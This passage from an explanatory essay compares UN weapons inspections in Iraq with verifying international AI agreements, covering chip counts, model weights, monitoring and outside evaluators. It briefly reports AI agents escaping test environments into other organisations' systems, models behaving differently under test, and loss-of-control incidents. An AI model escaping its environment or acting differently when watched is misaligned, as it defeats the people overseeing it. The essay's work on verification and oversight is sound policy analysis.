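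The strikes of December 1998 probably contributed least. They damaged buildings after most of the weapons had gone, and they ended the monitoring.

### Success or failure?

A 2021 article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, argues that the inspections succeeded. According to the article, UNSCOM, its successor UNMOVIC and the IAEA showed that inspectors can verify disarmament "to a high degree of confidence", and the Iraq Survey Group confirmed their findings.

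This is right about disarmament but overstates how much UNSCOM verified. UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported in 2002 and 2003 that they had found no revived banned weapons programmes, but UNSCOM had not reached such a conclusion when it left Iraq. In January 1999 it said it had no confidence that Iraq's biological weapons and the means to make them were gone. The Iraq Survey Group later showed that Iraq had no such weapons, but this did not confirm UNSCOM's assessment, because UNSCOM had said it did not know. UNSCOM's supporters were unsure too. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) credited it with dismantling most of Iraq's capabilities but judged that Iraq had hidden its chemical programme.

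In October 2002, five months before the invasion, Phillips argued that the inspections had failed. He said that inspections work only if the inspected state cooperates, and that Iraqi deceit had kept UNSCOM from ever learning the full extent of Iraq's weapons programs. He cited a panel of former inspectors who said that only about half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had surprised the Iraqis.

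If that estimate is even roughly correct, surprise searches were much less effective than their reputation suggests. UNSCOM still destroyed a great many weapons, but most of these were weapons that Iraq either handed over because the resolutions required it to or admitted to after inspectors confronted it with evidence.

Phillips also warned that weak inspections are worse than none because they create "a false sense of security". UNSCOM had created one before August 1995 by giving the Council favourable reports that it later had to withdraw. By 2002 the danger was the opposite. Phillips believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories in trucks and enough germs to kill everyone on earth. The searches after the invasion found neither. Iraq's long record of deception had made the existence of remaining weapons seem much more certain than it was.

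The inspections removed weapons but did not persuade governments that the weapons were gone. Iraq was mostly to blame for that failure, because it had lied and destroyed evidence. The United States and Britain shared responsibility because they bombed Iraq in December 1998, after which governments had to judge Iraq mainly on old evidence and intelligence.

### Why could UNSCOM disarm Iraq without proving it?

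An inspector who watches a crew destroy a rocket knows that it is gone. To prove that a country has disarmed, she must also know that it has no other rockets. A search that finds nothing is evidence of this only if it would probably have found any that remained.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state is hiding a large weapons plant. Inspectors would find such a plant 90 per cent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance that the plant exists falls to (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent.

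Suppose instead that the state might be hiding a few crates, which the same search would find only 10 per cent of the time. An empty search then lowers the chance that the crates exist from 50 per cent to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5), or about 47 per cent. The search makes a hidden plant unlikely but gives the observer almost no information about the crates.

The IAEA could say more than UNSCOM partly because a nuclear programme is harder to hide than a biological one. A state needs something like the huge plant at Tarmiya to make its own bomb material, and by 1999 the IAEA could report no sign that Iraq still had any practical means of producing it. Anthrax needs only simple, mostly dual-use equipment, and a useful quantity fits in a small building, so even another seven years of inspections might not have allowed UNSCOM to rule out hidden anthrax.

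The Amorim panel accepted that some uncertainty was inevitable when inspectors had to prove the absence of easily hidden items. How much uncertainty to accept was "a policy judgement", which meant the decision belonged to the Security Council. The Council never made it, and UNSCOM had no authority to make it instead.

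## What does the Iraqi case imply for inspecting AI?

UNSCOM's record suggests that inspectors could keep a good count of the specialised chips used to build advanced AI, but could not account for the AI models. Chips resemble Iraq's imported missiles, because a few manufacturers make and number them. A trained model is closer to Iraq's anthrax, because anyone who has the file can copy it. The comparison is weaker on politics, because Iraq had lost a war, whereas the leading AI powers, the United States and China, could refuse to admit inspectors.

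### What an inspector would check

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over text and other data. A large training run occupies thousands of chips in a data centre for weeks or months. It produces a file of numbers, called weights, which the company uses on other chips to answer users' questions.

| What to check | Closest case in Iraq | What inspectors could hope to learn |
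|---|---|---|
| Data centres | The enrichment plant at Tarmiya | Where the large ones are and how much power they use |
| AI chips | Imported missiles | How many exist and where, if the makers share their records |
| Training runs | Engine tests at missile stands | How large a run is, if something records it as it happens |
| Model weights | Anthrax | That a copy exists, but never that no other copy does |
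| Models in use | Dual-use factories under monitoring | How a model behaves in the tests they run |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs. Governments could use five of them, including satellite images, customs records and estimates of electricity use, without the other state's consent. Three require inspectors at data centres, chip factories or AI companies. UNSCOM used versions of most of these eight. The last two are new because they rely on chips that report their location or activity. Nobody has yet established how well some of this hardware would work.

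### Who can inspect AI at the end of 2026

By early December 2026 no international body had the right to inspect AI. In September, American and Chinese officials had discussed a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government explained how anyone would monitor this. The European Union hopes for a global agreement now that the American midterm elections are over, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

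The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent companies their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

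On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. That summer the two companies' AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but she still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

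Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A company cannot declare an incident it has not noticed. UNSCOM rarely had this problem. The Security Council could demand a full disclosure from Iraq because somebody there usually knew the answer.

In the United States, outside scrutiny depends largely on the companies' consent. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading companies signed in September, does not require this either, though the signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

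On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

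OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching an agreement with four outside groups, including METR. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

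Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this is much less than OpenAI had promised. None of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, one of the groups, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

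Iraq made a similar demand in July 1996, when it insisted on choosing whom UNSCOM interviewed. Unlike Iraq, OpenAI is not bound by a ceasefire resolution, and it has shown outsiders things it could probably have withheld. But the restriction could deprive the assessors of the same kind of information. UNSCOM came to doubt Iraq's account of its biological work partly because it noticed whom it had not met.

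### Counting chips

UNSCOM accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles because the supplier gave it delivery records and serial numbers. An AI inspectorate could ask chip makers for the same. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, so the records of a few firms would cover much of the world's supply.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that data centres submit confidential lists of their hardware, much as states list their nuclear material for the IAEA. Krawec rates the idea as hardly feasible for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

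A worked example shows how accurate the count would have to be. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors cannot explain 1 per cent of them, or 10,000. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run achieves 40 per cent of this because the chips spend time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the missing chips could perform:

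10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is close to the amount of computation that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Wasil and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs known in 2024 used roughly 10²⁵ operations. An inventory that was 99 per cent complete could therefore miss enough chips to train such a model in three months.

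If the inspectors matched UNSCOM's error for missiles, 2 in 819, about 2,400 of the million chips would be missing. Those chips would take about a year to do the same run. The better count would give inspectors nine more months to find a secret run, though one would still be possible.

UNSCOM needed more than six years to reach that accuracy, and it did much worse with other weapons. Its count of mustard shells fell 1.6 per cent short of Iraq's declaration, which it attributed to miscounting. Broken chips and clerical mistakes could easily produce a 1 per cent gap in an honest country. The country might therefore be hiding at most 10,000 chips, but the gap is poor evidence that it is hiding any.

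Inspectors could not rely on finding the missing chips from the air either. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 10,000 would draw 15 megawatts. Tarmiya's power supply was more than six times that, and inspectors still failed to recognise the site when they were inside it. Wasil and colleagues warn that estimates based on electricity use may reveal only large violations.

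UNSCOM could not settle how many missiles Iraq had built itself, because nobody outside Iraq had recorded them. Chips made without a foreign supplier pose the same problem, and China is now developing its own. Inspectors would need to count these chips at the factory gate. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

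Even a perfect count of the chips and their locations would not show what they were doing. A company can rent chips in another country without owning or moving them, and the United States has recently restricted Chinese access to advanced processors through overseas data centres. The same chips can also run permitted and forbidden work on the same day, just as Iraq developed its secret J-1 missile at sites where inspectors knew it was building a permitted one.

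Hidden chips lose value with age, unlike Iraq's mustard gas, which was still potent after seven years. Suppose inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of a country's chips. If the stock then doubled every year and they tracked every new chip, the missing ones would make up about 0.1 per cent of the total after three years. The newer chips would probably be faster too. But developers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with fewer operations, so old chips might stay useful for longer than their share suggests.

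### What nobody can count

A material balance works because an object is in one place at a time, but a model's weights can be in many places at once. Inspectors who watch a company delete a model know that one copy is gone but not whether others exist, which is the same difficulty UNSCOM had with anthrax.

Know-how is even harder to account for. In Iraq it outlasted the weapons, and an AI researcher who understands a training method cannot surrender that knowledge to an inspector. For reasons like these, many proposals focus on chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors can control chips more easily than data or algorithms because chips are physical.

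But a limit on computation is only a substitute for a limit on what models can do. UNSCOM and Iraq had a dispute of this kind over how far J-1 could fly. With AI, the limit can also become a worse substitute over time. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a more efficient training run could stay under the limit and still produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Developers can also improve a model's results without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question.

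Inspectors could test the models directly, but a model may behave differently in a test, which is a problem UNSCOM did not face. Anthropic gives this as a reason why evaluators need special expertise.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI than for chemical weapons, because the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This slightly overstates the difference, because UNSCOM spent years deciding what to do about fermenters, pesticide plants and chemicals that could become sarin, all of which had civilian uses. But UNSCOM could judge them against a list of forbidden weapons, and no government has agreed on such a list for AI models.

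### Inspecting at the speed of AI

Iraq took about four years to admit to its biological weapons programme. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so four years would cover two to eight cycles. By the time inspectors got a similar admission from an AI developer, the model might be obsolete, or the developer might have used it to build several better ones.

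Shorter delays would matter too. Iraq kept inspectors out of its presidential sites for about six months, long enough for two of the 90-day training runs in the example above. According to Daley, a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

UNSCOM's experience suggests that it is better to record activity as it happens than to reconstruct it later. UNSCOM failed to work out how much nerve agent Iraq had poured into the ground, but it could watch missile engine tests once it had cameras at the stands. A treaty could require data centres to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips and to declare large runs before starting them.

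The wider history of arms control supports this. In a database of 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits to investigate anything unusual. But monitoring records help only if the parties agree in advance what a gap in them means. When Iraq moved equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras in 1997, UNSCOM could draw no firm conclusion.

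Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends starting early with a limited system, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Iraq is one of his examples, because the IAEA's failure there persuaded governments to strengthen inspections everywhere. They had time to do so because the Gulf War interrupted Iraq's programme before it produced a bomb. An AI inspectorate could not count on a similar interruption after its first serious failure.

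### Access and secrecy

Delay harmed UNSCOM's searches for documents much more than its searches for factories, and the difference would be larger in AI inspections. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. It would fit on a portable drive and take less than half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. In 1997, Iraqis burned papers during a 50-minute wait. After a similar delay, an AI inspector could no longer be sure where the weights were.

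Nobody can remove 10,000 chips that quickly, so an agreement could safely let an operator keep inspectors waiting briefly at the gate of a data centre, provided that the records of what the chips had done were already out of the operator's control. A wait outside a company's offices would be riskier. Ekéus's rules for sensitive sites applied the same procedure whether the evidence was equipment that was hard to move or documents, and they failed where it was on paper.

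Exempted sites like Iraq's presidential compounds would be a bigger problem than delays, because one large building could hold the missing chips from the example. Armies and intelligence agencies will want exemptions for their computers. If inspectors could not track chips after they entered an exempt site, their count would soon be useless. One compromise would be to count the chips going in and limit how many each site could hold.

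States would have real secrets to protect from AI inspectors. According to Daley, an inspector checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work. UNSCOM faced the same problem with Saddam Hussein's security services.

AI inspectors might have a way around this that UNSCOM lacked. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in data centres and building a separate, shared centre that both sides have checked. The devices would supply evidence of what the chips had done, and the shared centre would test it against the rules. Inspectors would learn whether the operator had complied but little else about its work.

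Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data centres today but could within about five years of serious effort, even though they assume that developers will be able to spread a run across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. Daley is more cautious and considers it conjecture that such methods would keep secrets safe from a hostile state. He also argues that better analysis could help inspectors infer more from the same limited data, which would give the inspected state a reason to release less. No state has yet tested the proposal against a determined opponent.

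### Whom the inspectors work for

Baker finds that the IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to locate undeclared nuclear sites, and that these tips appear irreplaceable. An AI inspectorate would probably need them too, because lists of declared data centres would not reveal hidden ones. UNSCOM's history suggests that the inspectorate should accept photographs, trade records and informants' reports, but should not let a government operate its equipment or decode its data. An agreement could also protect each state's own satellite surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that did so, all in bilateral treaties.

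The United States hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera network. Devices for monitoring AI could be misused in the same way, and they would sit inside the most valuable data centres in the world. Technicians from every party would have to be able to inspect the devices and their software. Otherwise a government could reasonably refuse them, even if it was hiding nothing forbidden.

Staffing would also be difficult. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. UNSCOM was short of experts and borrowed them from governments, and some of them leaked its reports. An AI inspectorate might borrow experts from AI companies and could then expect similar leaks to competitors.

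Some of these conflicts of interest already exist. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. The EU's AI Office has asked experts whether it should require cooling-off periods and rotate individual evaluators, and plans a workshop on the subject in January 2027 (European Commission's *Call for participants*).

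### What to settle before the first dispute

The Security Council never decided how complete Iraq's accounts had to be. An AI agreement would have to set such a standard, for example by stating how many unexplained chips would trigger an investigation and how many would count as a violation. Engineers can calculate what a given number of chips could do, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

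Governments already accept more doubt about other states than the United States accepted about Iraq. Baker notes that, for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest safeguards had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Nobody treated those 60 as violators. Iraq's record of lying justified a stricter standard, but a treaty that required near certainty about every state's compliance would lead to accusations against many honest states.

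States also need to agree in advance on consequences that match the violation. Iraq gained nothing from settling the missile questions, because the oil embargo allowed no partial relief. Daley suggests graduated responses, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. A treaty could pair these with a fixed promise to restore normal terms once the state has answered a specific question.

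Unlike UNSCOM, the European Commission can both investigate a company and penalise it, without having to persuade fifteen governments after each refusal. But its power depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, so it would have little influence over a foreign military programme.

An agreement should also make it safer to admit problems. Iraq's largest disclosure, in 1995, led UNSCOM to trust Iraq less, and AI companies may fear a similar loss of trust. In November California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may be justified, but a company that expects every report to be used against it has a reason to report as little as it can. Lower penalties for prompt reports, and much higher ones for concealment, would reduce that incentive.

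Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start automatically when monitoring shows an unusual pattern of computing. They observe that states tend not to demand a special inspection of a country with a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would solve that problem, but a treaty would still need an agreed response when a country refuses to let inspectors in, as Iraq did with UNSCOM.

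### The objection that Iraq was a special case

Iraq accepted inspection because it had lost a war and could not sell its oil freely. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, so the Council could not impose a Resolution 687 on either. This suggests that treaties states joined by choice are better precedents. Baker reports that the strongest inspection systems under such treaties have had no known major failure. He concludes that, with preparation, checks on AI chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

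The objection is correct about enforcement and about the right to enter any building. No leading AI power will grant foreigners the access that Iraq promised in May 1991. Any agreement between the United States and China would have to be reciprocal, like the arrangement at the two missile factories. Some researchers in both countries are working on ways to verify one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses methods that both governments might accept, though it cautions that some are much less mature than others.

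Baker's evidence also calls for some caution. The good record partly reflects who agreed to the inspections, because states that plan to cheat can stay out of a strict treaty or leave it, as North Korea did before it acquired nuclear weapons. The record also comes from treaties about missiles and nuclear material, which inspectors can count.

The findings about evidence do not depend on Iraq's defeat. Files are easy to copy and missing records are ambiguous in any country. UNSCOM failed to account for Iraq's biological weapons despite its wide powers, so an inspectorate with fewer rights should not expect to do better with model weights, though it might with chips. A state that joined willingly and wanted to be believed would have reason to keep good records, whereas Iraq destroyed weapons without keeping any.

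Iraq would be a closer precedent if the great powers agreed on rules for AI and imposed them on other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. If such a coalition demanded inspections in a weaker country that had not wanted to join, it would face many of UNSCOM's problems, including a government that suspected the inspectors of working for its enemies. That government would also know that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons left, so the coalition would have to convince it that compliance would end the pressure.
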